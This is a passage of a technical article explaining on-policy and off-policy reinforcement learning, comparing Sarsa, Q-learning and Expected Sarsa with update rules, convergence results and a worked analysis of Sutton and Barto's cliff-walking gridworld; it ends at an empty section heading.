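# On-policy and off-policy value learning, and why Sarsa avoids the cliff that Q-learning walks along

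## What do "on-policy" and "off-policy" mean?

On-policy and off-policy learning are two approaches to estimating future reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. How much reward the program can expect after an action depends on how it behaves afterwards. An on-policy method estimates the value of the behaviour the program actually follows, including the random actions it takes to learn. An off-policy method estimates the value of some other behaviour, usually the best one the program has found so far. Sarsa is the standard on-policy method, and its off-policy counterpart is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins developed in 1989. A well-known textbook example uses a small grid with a cliff along one side. Sarsa learns a detour, while Q-learning learns the shortest path, right along the edge,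 and sometimes falls off because it is still experimenting.

### States, rewards and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the textbook that the cliff example comes from, divides the problem into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step, the agent observes the current state, such as its square on a grid, and chooses an action, such as moving left. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The state should contain everything about the past that affects the future, so that the agent can decide from the state alone.

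The designer uses the reward to specify what the agent should achieve. To teach a robot to leave a maze quickly, for example, a designer can give it a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible in the long run, which may mean accepting a smaller reward on the next step.

Many tasks break up naturally into episodes, such as single games or single trips through the maze. An episode ends in a terminal state, and the next one starts afresh. The return from a given step is the sum of all the rewards from there to the end of the episode. Some tasks never end, and their sum could grow without limit, so researchers often multiply later rewards by a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1:

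G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here G_t is the return after step t, and R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t. If the remaining rewards are −1, −1 and +10 and γ is 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. Without discounting (γ = 1), it would be 8. The formula can be shortened to G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}, which means the return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on.

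Jensen (2023) gives three interpretations of γ in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*: the agent may care more about early rewards, the task may have a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step, or γ may only serve to make the estimates less noisy. The third interpretation fits best with the practice of testing trained agents without discounting. The relevant grid examples from Sutton and Barto all use γ = 1.

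### Policies and values

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It specifies the probability of taking each available action in each state. If a policy always picks the same action in a given state, that action has probability 1.

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return for an agent that starts in that state and follows the policy. The action value, usually written Q(s, a), is the expected return for an agent that first takes action a in state s, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and then follows the policy. Action values are more convenient for making decisions. An agent that stores a value for each action in each state can pick the action with the largest value, whereas an agent with only state values must also know where each action would lead.

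The distinction between on-policy and off-policy depends on the words "follows the policy", which appear in both definitions. The value of a square on a grid is defined only once we specify how the agent will move from there. Jensen computed the values of the squares in a grid with a cliff under two policies. The squares beside the cliff had high values for an agent that followed the best policy, but low values for one that moved at random, even when they were close to the goal, because it often fell.

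The agent could learn these numbers from experience by averaging the returns it records at the end of each episode. Sarsa and Q-learning are both temporal-difference methods, which correct each estimate using the next one, before the episode ends. Sutton and Barto describe this as learning "a guess from a guess".

Their illustration is a drive home from work. The driver leaves the highway and expects to need another 15 minutes. Ten minutes later she is stuck behind a slow truck and expects to need 10 more. She in fact arrives 23 minutes after leaving the highway. If she waits for the outcome, she will correct her estimate of 15 towards 23. With temporal-difference learning she can correct it while she is still behind the truck, towards 20: the 10 minutes that have passed plus the 10 she now expects. That number is the update target, the number towards which the learner moves a stored value.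 How far the value moves depends on the step size α. With α = ½, the estimate of 15 would rise to 17.5. In symbols, for the value V of a state,

V(S_t) ← V(S_t) + α[R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t)].

The second guess may also be wrong, and here it was 3 minutes too low. But for a fixed policy, the errors average out over many trips. Sutton and Barto report proofs that the estimates in a table converge to the true values if the step size shrinks suitably.

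The driver in this example only makes predictions. When an agent also has to choose its actions and learn their values, the second guess must include an assumption about what the agent will do next, because the remaining reward depends on those actions. The formula above doesn't specify that assumption. The update target can be based on the agent's real behaviour, including its stray moves, or on the best behaviour it knows.

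### Why a learner must explore

These two would be the same if the agent always took the action with the highest estimated value. A learner that follows this greedy policy from the start tends to get stuck on suboptimal actions, because the reward measures only how good the chosen action was. The agent has to try other actions to find out whether they are better.

Sutton and Barto measured how much reward a learner loses by not trying other actions. They generated 2,000 random problems, each with ten actions that gave noisy rewards, and let several learners make 1,000 choices in each. The purely greedy learner found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best action were low, and it never tried that action again. Its reward levelled off at about 1 per choice, when the best possible was about 1.55.

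The usual remedy is the ε-greedy policy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the greedy action, and with probability ε it draws an action at random from all those available, each with the same chance. Since the random draw can also land on the greedy action, the exact probabilities, with |A| for the number of actions, are:

- greedy action: 1 − ε + ε/|A|
- each other action: ε/|A|

With ten actions and ε = 0.1, a learner chooses the greedy action with probability 0.91. This is why the learner with ε = 0.1 in the same experiment never chose the best action more than 91% of the time, even after finding it. With ε = 0.01 the limit is 99.1%, but that learner took longer to find the best action.

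On a grid with four moves and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the greedy move with probability 0.925 and each of the other three with probability 0.025. So on 7.5% of steps, it takes a move other than the one it estimates to be best. The chance that it takes the greedy move fifteen times in a row is 0.925¹⁵, or about 31%.

### Behaviour policy and target policy

A learning agent must estimate how good each action is if it acts well afterwards, but it cannot always act well afterwards because it has to keep exploring other actions. Distinguishing between two policies resolves this conflict. The behaviour policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions while it learns, including exploratory ones. The target policy is the rule whose value the agent is estimating.

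Learning is on-policy when the target policy and the behaviour policy are the same, and off-policy when they differ. Sutton and Barto explain that off-policy data are "off" the target policy because they come from an agent that was following a different policy. Rawat (2026) makes the same distinction in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, but also calls the behaviour policy the "logging policy".

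McGill University's *Lecture 20*, a set of course slides on off-policy learning, describes the typical off-policy pairing as a greedy target policy and an exploratory behaviour policy. Q-learning with ε-greedy action selection uses this pairing, so its two policies can be very close. On the four-move grid with ε = 0.1, they choose different actions on 7.5% of steps, and with ε = 0 they would be identical.

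The two policies can also be very different. The behaviour policy may belong to an older version of the agent, a human expert or a conventional controller that does not learn. Off-policy learning requires coverage, which means that the behaviour policy must at least occasionally take every action that the target policy might take. For example, an agent cannot estimate the value of turning left from the records of a driver who never turned left.

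Sutton and Barto call the on-policy approach a compromise because it learns the value of a nearly best policy that still explores, rather than the value of the best policy. In their account, an on-policy agent never stops exploring and looks for the best policy under that condition. Whether this is a defect depends on how the agent will be used. If it will keep making random moves, the value of a policy without random moves doesn't measure how well the agent will perform.

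The term "evaluation policy" has two meanings. Many researchers use it for the target policy, because "policy evaluation" is the technical term for estimating the expected return of a given policy. (The first edition of Sutton and Barto's book used "estimation policy".) But people also speak of evaluating an agent when they mean testing it after training, and then the "evaluation policy" is whatever policy the agent runs during the test. Both are the greedy policy for a Q-learning agent tested without exploration, but they usually differ for Sarsa, because its target policy explores and the test policy usually does not. From here on, "target policy" means only the policy whose expected return is being estimated, and "greedy evaluation" means a test of the learned policy with exploration switched off.

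### Two ways to score a learner

Greedy evaluation measures how good the learned policy is once exploration stops. The training return, which is the reward per episode with exploration still on, measures how well the agent does while it is learning. A learning curve may show either, and a reader who does not check which one can easily draw the wrong conclusion about a method.

Another grid from Sutton and Barto shows the gap. A crosswind pushes the agent upwards in the middle columns, and every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. They ran Sarsa with ε = 0.1. After 8,000 time steps, the greedy policy had long been optimal and needed 15 steps from start to goal, but the agent still took about 17 on average because it kept making random moves. The same learned values therefore give a score of −15 in greedy evaluation and about −17 in training.

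Two extra steps are not enough to change which route is best, but stray moves can change it if they do much more harm on one route than on the other. Suppose a learner driver makes the same trip every day and can take either a narrow road beside a ditch or a wide road with a grass verge. The narrow road takes 10 minutes and the wide one 14. Now and then she tries something new at a bend. On the wide road this adds no time. On the narrow road it puts her in the ditch on one trip in ten, and getting out takes an hour.

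While she experiments, the narrow road takes 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 16 minutes on average, and the wide road takes 14. An on-policy learner would compare these times and take the wide road. An off-policy learner would compare the times without experiments, which are 10 minutes for the narrow road and 14 for the wide road, and take the narrow road. Her trip would take 2 minutes a day longer than the on-policy learner's while she kept experimenting. After she stopped, it would take 4 minutes a day less, if the on-policy learner kept to the wide road.

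Both learners have calculated correctly, but they have estimated the values of different policies. Which estimate is more useful depends on whether the ditches matter. They do on a public road, where each one is a real accident. In a simulator they only use computing time, so greedy evaluation is probably all that matters. The disagreement also depends on how often the experiments go wrong. The two roads take the same time on average when 60 minutes times the chance of a ditch equals the 4 minutes that the narrow road saves, which is a chance of one in fifteen. Below that, both learners take the narrow road.

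## How do Sarsa and Q-learning update their values, and what does each converge to?

Sarsa and Q-learning both keep a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every action in every state, and both update one entry after each step. Their formulas differ in one term, the estimate of the reward still to come. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next, while Q-learning uses the highest value in the next state, whichever action the agent takes there.

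- Sarsa: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]
- Q-learning: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ max_a Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

In both formulas, the agent takes action A in state S, receives the reward R and arrives in state S′. In Sarsa's formula, A′ is the action it takes next. The expression max_a Q(S′, a) means the largest value in the table for any action a available in S′. As before, α is the step size and γ the discount rate.

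Sarsa is named after the five items used in its update: state, action, reward, next state and next action. Q-learning uses only the first four, so it can learn from a step without knowing which action the agent took next.

### One step of each algorithm

Both algorithms can start with any numbers in the table, except that the value of a terminal state must be 0, because no reward follows it. Both usually choose their actions with the ε-greedy policy for the current table. They then repeat these steps until the episode ends:

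| | Sarsa | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Start of episode | Choose A in the start state | |
| 1 | Take A, observe R and S′ | Choose A in S and take it, observe R and S′ |
| 2 | Choose A′ in S′ | Find the largest Q(S′, a) |
| 3 | Update Q(S, A) with Q(S′, A′) | Update Q(S, A) with max_a Q(S′, a) |
| 4 | S′ becomes S, and A′ becomes A | S′ becomes S |

The order of updating and choosing the next action matters a little. Sarsa must choose A′ before it updates, and must then take that action on the next step. Q-learning updates first and chooses its next action from the updated table. On the last step of an episode, the future term is 0 in both formulas, so both algorithms make the same correction.

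### The same step under three rules

Suppose the agent arrives in a state S′ with two actions, whose current values are 10 and 2. With ε = 0.1, it takes the better action with probability 0.95 and the worse one with probability 0.05. If it takes the worse one, Sarsa's future term is 2 and Q-learning's is 10.

To complete the update, suppose the reward is −1, the old value of Q(S, A) is 6, the step size is ½ and γ = 1. Sarsa's update target is −1 + 2 = 1, so it lowers the value from 6 to 3.5. Q-learning's target for the same step is −1 + 10 = 9, so it raises the value from 6 to 7.5.

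On most visits they would have agreed. When the agent takes the better action, both targets are 9. If the values in S′ stay at 10 and 2, Sarsa's target is 9 on 95% of visits and 1 on the other 5%, which averages 8.6. Expected Sarsa uses this average directly instead of waiting for it to emerge from many visits:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ Σ_a π(a|S′) Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

Here π(a|S′) is the probability that the target policy takes action a in S′. If the target policy is the agent's own ε-greedy policy, the future term is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6.

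| Method | Future term | Update target | New value, from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa (worse action taken) | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Q-learning | 10 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Expected Sarsa | 9.6 | 8.6 | 7.3 |

Expected Sarsa takes more computation than Sarsa because it adds up the values of all the actions in S′, but its target no longer jumps between 9 and 1 depending on the random choice of A′. Sutton and Barto report that Expected Sarsa generally performs slightly better than Sarsa with the same amount of experience.

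The target policy in this formula doesn't have to be the policy the agent follows, so Expected Sarsa can be on-policy or off-policy depending on which probabilities the designer puts into the sum. If two actions are worth 10 and 2, a greedy target policy gives the better action probability 1 and the worse one 0, and the future term is 1 × 10 + 0 × 2 = 10. This is the maximum of the two values, so Expected Sarsa with a greedy target policy is exactly Q-learning. The same holds when several actions tie for best, because any average of equal values is that same value. With an ε-greedy target policy, the future term is 10 − 4ε, which falls steadily from Q-learning's 10 as ε increases.

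### Are they the same without exploration?

If the agent always takes the action with the highest value, Q(S′, A′) equals the maximum over actions in S′. The two update rules are then identical, as Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) point out in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. In an exercise in their book, Sutton and Barto ask whether Sarsa and Q-learning would then be exactly the same algorithm, with the same action selections and the same updates.

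Even when both methods select actions greedily, Sarsa and Q-learning can behave differently, because Sarsa chooses its next action before the update and Q-learning chooses after it. For example, suppose an agent is beside a wall, in a square where "left" has a value of 0 and "up" has a value of −0.2. Every move gives a reward of −1, with γ = 1 and α = ½. The agent moves left, hits the wall and stays in the same square, so S′ = S. The highest value there is still 0, so both methods compute a target of −1 and lower the value of "left" to −0.5. But Sarsa has already chosen "left" again, so its agent hits the wall a second time. Q-learning chooses using the updated values, so its agent goes up. From then on, the two agents have different experiences and make different updates.

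In a table this can happen only when a move leaves the agent in the same state, because the update changes no values in any other state. With a neural network it can happen on any step, because one correction can shift the values of many states.

Purely greedy learning can get stuck with either method, but Singh and colleagues note that it has worked very well in some applications, including the best backgammon program of its time.

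### The equations behind the updates

An entry in the table stops drifting when it equals the average of its update targets. If that is true of every entry at once, the table solves a system of equations, one for each state and action. Let R(s, a) be the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′|s, a) the probability that this leads to state s′. For Q-learning the equations are

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) max_b Q\*(s′, b).

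This is the Bellman optimality equation. Its solution, Q\*, gives the optimal action values, which are the expected returns for an agent that behaves as well as possible after the first action. The equation does not involve ε or any other part of the behaviour policy, so Q-learning would still estimate the same values if the agent always acted at random.

For Sarsa with a fixed ε, the maximum gives way to an average over the actions of an ε-greedy agent:

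Q_ε(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) [(1 − ε) max_b Q_ε(s′, b) + (ε/|A|) Σ_b Q_ε(s′, b)].

The first term in the brackets covers the steps on which the agent acts greedily, and the second covers the steps on which it picks an action at random. On-policy Expected Sarsa has the same solution, because its target is the average of Sarsa's targets. With ε = 0 the equation becomes Q-learning's, and with ε = 1 it gives the values of moving entirely at random.

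Singh and colleagues prove that Sarsa's equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, even though the values depend on the policy, which is greedy most of the time, and the greedy action depends on the values. Suppose there were two solutions, and let d be the largest difference between any two corresponding entries. The quantities in the brackets could then differ by at most d, since neither a maximum nor an average can enlarge the largest difference between two tables. Multiplying by γ shrinks this to at most γd. Because the two sides of each equation are equal, d could not be larger than γd, so d must be 0 and the two solutions are the same.

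The two equations can lead to different greedy actions. Suppose both actions in the state with the values 10 and 2 end the episode with those rewards. In an earlier state, the agent can either go on to this state, with a reward of −1, or leave, which ends the episode with a reward of 8.8. Both methods learn the value 8.8 for leaving. For going on, Q-learning converges to −1 + 10 = 9 and Sarsa with ε = 0.1 converges to −1 + 9.6 = 8.6. Q-learning's greedy action is therefore to go on, while Sarsa's is to leave.

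While both agents keep exploring with ε = 0.1, Sarsa earns an average of 0.95 × 8.8 + 0.05 × 8.6 = 8.79 per episode, and Q-learning earns 0.95 × 8.6 + 0.05 × 8.8 = 8.61. With exploration switched off, Q-learning's policy earns 9 and Sarsa's earns 8.8. Sarsa's value for going on is 9 − 4ε, which exceeds 8.8 when ε is below 0.05, so both methods then prefer to go on.

Singh and colleagues built a similar example with three states, two actions and γ = 0.9. Without exploration, the first action in one of the states is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, it too often makes a bad move in the state that follows, and the order reverses, with the first action now worth 58.6 and the second 58.8. The difference is small, but they note that it can be much larger in other environments.

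They also prove that Sarsa's solution, the ε-greedy policy for Q_ε, is the best one available to an agent that has to explore. It has the highest expected return among all policies that give one action in each state probability 1 − ε + ε/|A| and every other action ε/|A|. Their proof treats a ranking of the actions as a single action. The agent chooses a ranking, and its move is then drawn at random, with a fixed probability for each rank. The best choice in this modified problem is to rank the actions by value, as the ε-greedy policy does. The ε-greedy policy for Q\* generally isn't the best of these policies, so Q-learning generally doesn't find the best way to behave while exploring.

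### When Q-learning reaches the optimal values

Having the right equation doesn't yet guarantee that the updates lead to its solution. Each update uses one random outcome and other estimates that may still be wrong. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning reaches Q\* with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.
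- The table has a separate entry for each state and action.
- The rewards are bounded, and γ is less than 1.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

The last condition requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum, because otherwise the learner might never get far enough away from a bad initial value. It also requires their squares to have a finite sum, because otherwise random outcomes could keep changing the estimate forever. Using α = 1/n on the nth update of an entry meets both requirements, since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit while 1 + ¼ + ⅑ + … stays below 1.65. A constant step size, which many experiments use, meets only the first, so the estimates may keep fluctuating if the outcomes are random.

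Watkins and Dayan based their proof on an imaginary card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size from one step the agent has taken. The cards are stacked in the order of the steps, on top of a card that holds the table's initial values. A player in state x who chooses action a searches from the top of the pile for the first card with that state and action. She then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability α, the step size on that card.

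If she gets heads, she collects the reward on the card and moves to the next state written there, then continues with only the cards below that card. If she gets tails, she throws the card away and keeps searching. If she reaches the bottom card, the game ends and she receives the initial value for x and a.

The best expected score in this game always equals the number in the Q-learning table. With probability α, the player uses the newest matching card and gets its reward plus the discounted best score from the next state. With probability 1 − α, she falls back on the older cards, whose best score is the previous table entry. The Q-learning update combines the same two quantities with the same weights. As the pile grows, the game's rewards and moves get closer to those of the real environment, so its best scores approach the real optimal values.

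The proof also shows why the behaviour policy can be almost anything. Each card only has to record what followed an action, not why the agent chose it. Watkins and Dayan note that the steps don't have to form a continuous sequence. But the agent must keep adding cards for every state and action. They argue that this strong condition is unavoidable, because without it no method could guarantee finding the best policy in a random environment.

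### When Sarsa reaches them too

A convergence proof for Sarsa needs more assumptions about how the agent explores, because Sarsa's targets depend on the actions the agent takes. Singh and colleagues treat two cases. In the first, exploration never fades, as with a fixed ε. If the conditions on the value table, step sizes and rewards hold and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, Sarsa's values converge to Q_ε. Unless ε is 0, Q_ε generally differs from the optimal values.

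In the second case, exploration fades to zero, but the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. Singh and colleagues call such a policy GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". They prove that under a GLIE policy Sarsa's values converge to Q\* and its behaviour converges to an optimal policy. They reach this result by splitting Sarsa's target into Q-learning's target and a correction:

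R + γ Q(S′, A′) = [R + γ max_a Q(S′, a)] + γ [Q(S′, A′) − max_a Q(S′, a)]

The correction is 0 whenever the agent takes a greedy action. In the example with values of 10 and 2, it is −8 when the agent takes the worse action, which happens with probability ε/2, so it averages −4ε. That is −0.4 for ε = 0.1 and −0.04 for ε = 0.01. Because the values in the table stay bounded, the average correction goes to 0 as ε does, and Sarsa's average update approaches Q-learning's. In the longer version of the example, Sarsa would change its preference from leaving to going on once ε had fallen below 0.05 and its values had adjusted.

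Exploration must not fade too quickly. If ε were ½ on the first visit to a state, ¼ on the second, ⅛ on the third and so on, the agent would make only one random draw there on average, however many times it returned. It could easily miss a good action permanently. Singh and colleagues show that ε = c/n is slow enough, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the random draws never stop, though they become very rare. With c = ½, the agent makes about 4 random draws in its first 1,000 visits to a state and only about 7 in its first million. The theorem guarantees the result in the limit, but it doesn't specify how long the agent will take to get close.

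Fading exploration also helps Q-learning. Its values converge to Q\* under any behaviour that explores thoroughly enough, but with a fixed ε the agent keeps making random moves even after it has learned those values. With a GLIE policy, its behaviour becomes optimal too. Both methods therefore reach the same values and an optimal policy if exploration fades on a suitable schedule, but they learn different values while the agent is still exploring.

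That may be most of the time the agent is in use. An agent that has almost stopped exploring adapts slowly if the environment changes, which is a reason to keep ε fixed. But Singh and colleagues' theorem for fixed ε requires the step size to shrink to zero, so the agent ends up still exploring but unable to learn from what it finds. They call this approach "somewhat self-contradictory".

The theorems also leave out some common tasks. Singh and colleagues assume that γ is below 1. Watkins and Dayan sketch an extension of their proof to γ = 1, but only for tasks in which the agent is bound to reach a terminal state whatever it does. A grid with γ = 1 doesn't strictly meet this condition, because an agent could walk back and forth between two squares forever. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) gives another convergence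 proof for Q-learning, and Singh and colleagues later extended a theorem from this line of work to Sarsa. All these results assume that the values are stored in a table. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside that setting, for example when a neural network estimates the values.

### Where the algorithms came from

Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge and outlined the convergence proof that he and Dayan completed three years later. Rummery and Niranjan (1994), also at Cambridge, developed Sarsa, among other algorithms, while looking for ways to combine Q-learning with neural networks. They called it "Modified Connectionist Q-Learning", where "connectionist" refers to neural networks. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and found the modified rule more robust than standard Q-learning.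 Rummery (1995) shortened the name to "Modified Q-Learning" in his thesis, and Richard Sutton introduced the name Sarsa in 1996. Singh and colleagues published a convergence proof for Sarsa in 2000, which was, to their knowledge, the first for any on-policy algorithm that learns to choose actions.

John Holland's "bucket brigade" method of 1986, which predates Sarsa, passed credit backwards along a chain of rules that had triggered one another. Sutton and Barto report that a simplified version of its modern form is nearly identical to Sarsa.

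Sutton and Barto credit Expected Sarsa to George John, who presented it under a variant of the name Q-learning. The title of his one-page conference paper, *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal* (John, 1994), describes the case where exploration lowers the value of the best move from 9 to 8.6, below the other move's 8.8. Sutton and Barto didn't know of his work when they set the same algorithm as an exercise in the 1998 first edition of their book, and neither did Harm van Seijen and his colleagues when they analysed it in 2009. Both groups treated Expected Sarsa only as an on-policy method. In 2011, Hado van Hasselt described the general version, in which the target policy can differ from the behaviour policy, and called it "General Q-learning".

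## Why does Sarsa leave the cliff edge while Q-learning keeps to it?

Sutton and Barto use cliff walking, Example 6.6 in their book, to show how an on-policy and an off-policy method differ. Both agents explore with the same fixed ε, but only Sarsa's values account for exploratory moves. This difference hardly mattered on the windy grid, where an exploratory move usually added only a step or two, but beside the cliff such a move can lead to a reward of −100.

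### The grid and its rules

The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner, and the ten squares in between are the cliff. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, the documentation for a version of the task in a popular library of test environments, gives the same layout. With S for the start, G for the goal and C for the cliff, it looks like this:

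```
top row      .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
middle row   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
edge row     .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
bottom row   S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it always moves in the direction it chooses unless the outer wall blocks it, in which case it stays in the same square. Every move gives a reward of −1, except a move into the cliff, which gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start.

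An episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, as R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP* states (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the formal name for this kind of problem). One episode can therefore include several falls, and its return includes the penalty for each, without discounting (γ = 1).

The agent can cross the grid along any of the three upper rows:

| Route | Moves | Return without stray moves |
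|---|---|---|
| Edge row | 1 up, 11 right, 1 down | −13 |
| Middle row | 2 up, 11 right, 2 down | −15 |
| Top row | 3 up, 11 right, 3 down | −17 |

The edge row is safe and is the best route for an agent that never makes a stray move. But both agents in the example choose actions ε-greedily with ε = 0.1, so with four moves available, they take the greedy move with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025.

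### What the two agents learned

Sutton and Barto plotted both agents' training return over 500 episodes. After an early phase, Q-learning had learned the values of the optimal policy and walked along the row beside the cliff. Sarsa learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid. IntroRL's *Chapter 6 TD Learning*, which documents a program that reproduces examples from their book, describes this route as running along the top.

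During learning, Sarsa's total reward settles near −25 per episode and Q-learning's near −50, even though Q-learning learns the better route. If both agents stopped exploring and acted greedily, Q-learning would do better, because its route gives −13 and Sarsa's gives −17.

Weatherwax (2005) also reports that Sarsa's path stayed as far from the cliff as possible, while Q-learning's stayed as close as possible. Jensen shows the same contrast with ε = 0.3.

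### One square on the edge

The values in a single square already show most of the difference. Take the square in the edge row from which the goal is six moves away, five to the right and one down. If the agent acted optimally after its next move, the four moves would have these values:

| Move | What follows | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 more moves to the goal | −6 |
| Up | 7 more moves | −8 |
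| Left | 7 more moves | −8 |
| Down | −100, then 13 moves from the start | −113 |

Q-learning takes the largest of these numbers, so it values the square at −6. Its table also contains the −113 for moving "down" off the cliff, but this doesn't affect the square's value because "down" is never the best move here.

An ε-greedy agent doesn't always get −6. It moves right with probability 0.925 and makes each of the other moves with probability 0.025. Its average is

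0.925 × (−6) + 0.025 × (−8 − 8 − 113) = −5.55 − 3.225 = −8.775.

On-policy Expected Sarsa would use this number as its future term, and Sarsa's future terms average out to it over many visits. It is 2.775 lower than Q-learning's −6. The cliff accounts for 2.675 of the difference, and the stray moves up and left account for the other 0.1.

Walking along the middle row instead of the edge row adds two moves to the trip. So the agent loses more reward, on average, from the risk of falling at one edge square than from a detour that avoids all ten.

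### How a fall changes the two tables

Sarsa learns from single steps instead of calculating this average, and most steps show no sign of danger. Suppose both tables already contain the optimal values, and the agent is one square further back, seven moves from the goal. "Right" has a value of −7 there, and "up" and "left" have −9. The agent moves right, and in the next square it randomly picks "down".

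Sarsa has now chosen its next action, so its update target for the move to the right is −1 − 113 = −114. With a step size of ½, the value of "right" drops from −7 to −60.5. Q-learning's target for the same move is −1 − 6 = −7, so its value for "right" stays at −7.

When the agent falls, both methods compute a target of −100 plus a value for the start, and use it to update the value of "down" in the square where the agent slipped. In Q-learning, a fall directly affects only this value, and the agent already avoids that move whenever it acts greedily. The value of walking along the edge therefore stays the same however often the agent falls. An agent without stray moves would not have fallen, so Q-learning is not failing to learn from the falls.

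For Sarsa, the same accident changes the route. In the square before the fall, "right" is now worth −60.5, far below the −9 for "up", so on its next visit the agent prefers to leave the edge row or go back the way it came. Even with a smaller step size of α = 0.1, "right" would have dropped to −17.7, still below −9.

The value can recover, but only slowly. The agent now moves right from that square only when it explores, on 2.5% of its visits. If the other values stay the same and the next move is always safe, each try moves the value halfway back towards −7: to −33.75, −20.4, −13.7, −10.3 and −8.7. So "right" takes five tries, or about 200 visits, to overtake "up" again. The agent also visits the edge row less often once it prefers another route.

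With a small step size and many visits, Sarsa's estimate depends more on the average target than on any single accident. For "right" in this square, the average target is −1 − 8.775 = −9.775. That is already lower than the −9 for "up", although it includes only the stray moves in the next square.

### How the losses add up

Every edge square between the agent and the goal adds a similar loss, and Sarsa's updates carry these losses backwards. The square next to the goal's column has only its own risk. The square before it has its own risk and that of the square ahead, and so on back to the start of the cliff. A square from which the goal is n moves away adds a loss of

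0.025 × (117 − n),

because "up" and "left" are each 2 worse than "right", and "down" is 113 − n worse. The loss is 2.875 in the last square beside the cliff and 2.65 in the first. The square directly above the goal adds only 0.125, since a stray move there wastes at most two steps.

The next table uses these losses to compare two choices at different points in the edge row: going right and staying on the edge, or going up and finishing along the middle row.

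| Moves to the goal | Right, then along the edge | Up, then along the middle row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.1 | −4 |
| 3 | −6.0 | −5 |
| 4 | −9.9 | −6 |
| 6 | −17.5 | −8 |
| 8 | −25.0 | −10 |
| 11 | −36.1 | −13 |
| 12 (above the start) | −39.8 | −14 |

Neither column includes stray moves in the present square, because they are equally likely whichever move the agent prefers. The last column also leaves out stray moves in the middle row. Including them would lower the values at the bottom of the table by a few points. The other column is slightly too high as well, because it assumes all goes well after a fall.

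In the last square beside the cliff, going right is still better, because the agent is already in the only dangerous square left. One square further back, with only three moves to go, going up is better. An agent that keeps exploring at this rate should therefore leave the edge row from almost anywhere along the cliff.

The last line of the table shows the choice that decides the route, which is whether the agent turns right along the edge or goes up another row from the square above the start. Q-learning assigns these moves values of −12 and −14, so it turns right. For an ε-greedy agent that would stay on the edge, going up is worth about 26 points more than turning right.

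### How often the agent falls

The same probabilities largely explain the −50 in Sutton and Barto's graph. They don't do this calculation, but it follows from their rules. On the edge route, one stray move can take the agent into the cliff from 11 squares: the ten edge squares above the cliff, where the dangerous move is "down", and the start, where it is "right".

If the agent passes through each of them once, it gets across without falling with probability 0.975¹¹, or about 0.757, so about 24% of its attempts end in the cliff. After a fall it starts again and may fall again, so it averages 0.243/0.757 = 0.32 falls per finished episode, or about one every three episodes.

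Each fall subtracts 100 points, so falls lower the total by about 32 points per episode. The 13 moves of the route bring it to −45. The agent also loses about 2 points to steps it took before falling, and a few more to stray moves that don't lead straight into the cliff. Some of these stray moves only waste a step or two, while others put the agent back in a dangerous square, where it again risks falling.

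Solving the value equations for an ε-greedy agent on this route gives a return between about −46 and −52, depending on what the agent does after an exploratory move up into the middle row. It can step back down or move right, and Q-learning assigns both actions the same value. Moving right gives the better training return because it keeps the agent away from the edge for a while.

Q-learning learns a value of −13 for the start state, which is correct for its target policy, but its behaviour policy earns about −50 per episode.

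Q-learning's return varies widely between episodes. In about three quarters of them the agent doesn't fall, and its return is around −15, which is better than Sarsa's expected return on the top row. In about 18% it falls once, and its return is near −120. In the remaining 6% or so it falls at least twice. Q-learning's agent therefore does better than Sarsa's in most episodes, but its average return is much worse.

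Sarsa can't avoid the cliff entirely either, because the start is next to it, and a stray move to the right from there leads to a fall. These falls lower the average return by about 2.6 points per episode. Together with the 17 moves along the top row, they bring it to −19.6, and stray moves that don't cause a fall lower it to about −22. The published curve is a few points lower than that, probably because an agent that keeps changing its values doesn't always take its best route.

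Harm van Seijen and his colleagues, who used the same task in their 2009 analysis of Expected Sarsa, suggest that Q-learning first learns routes that take a detour to the goal, then gradually moves them closer to the cliff. Each change improves the greedy policy but lowers the return during training.

### When the detour pays

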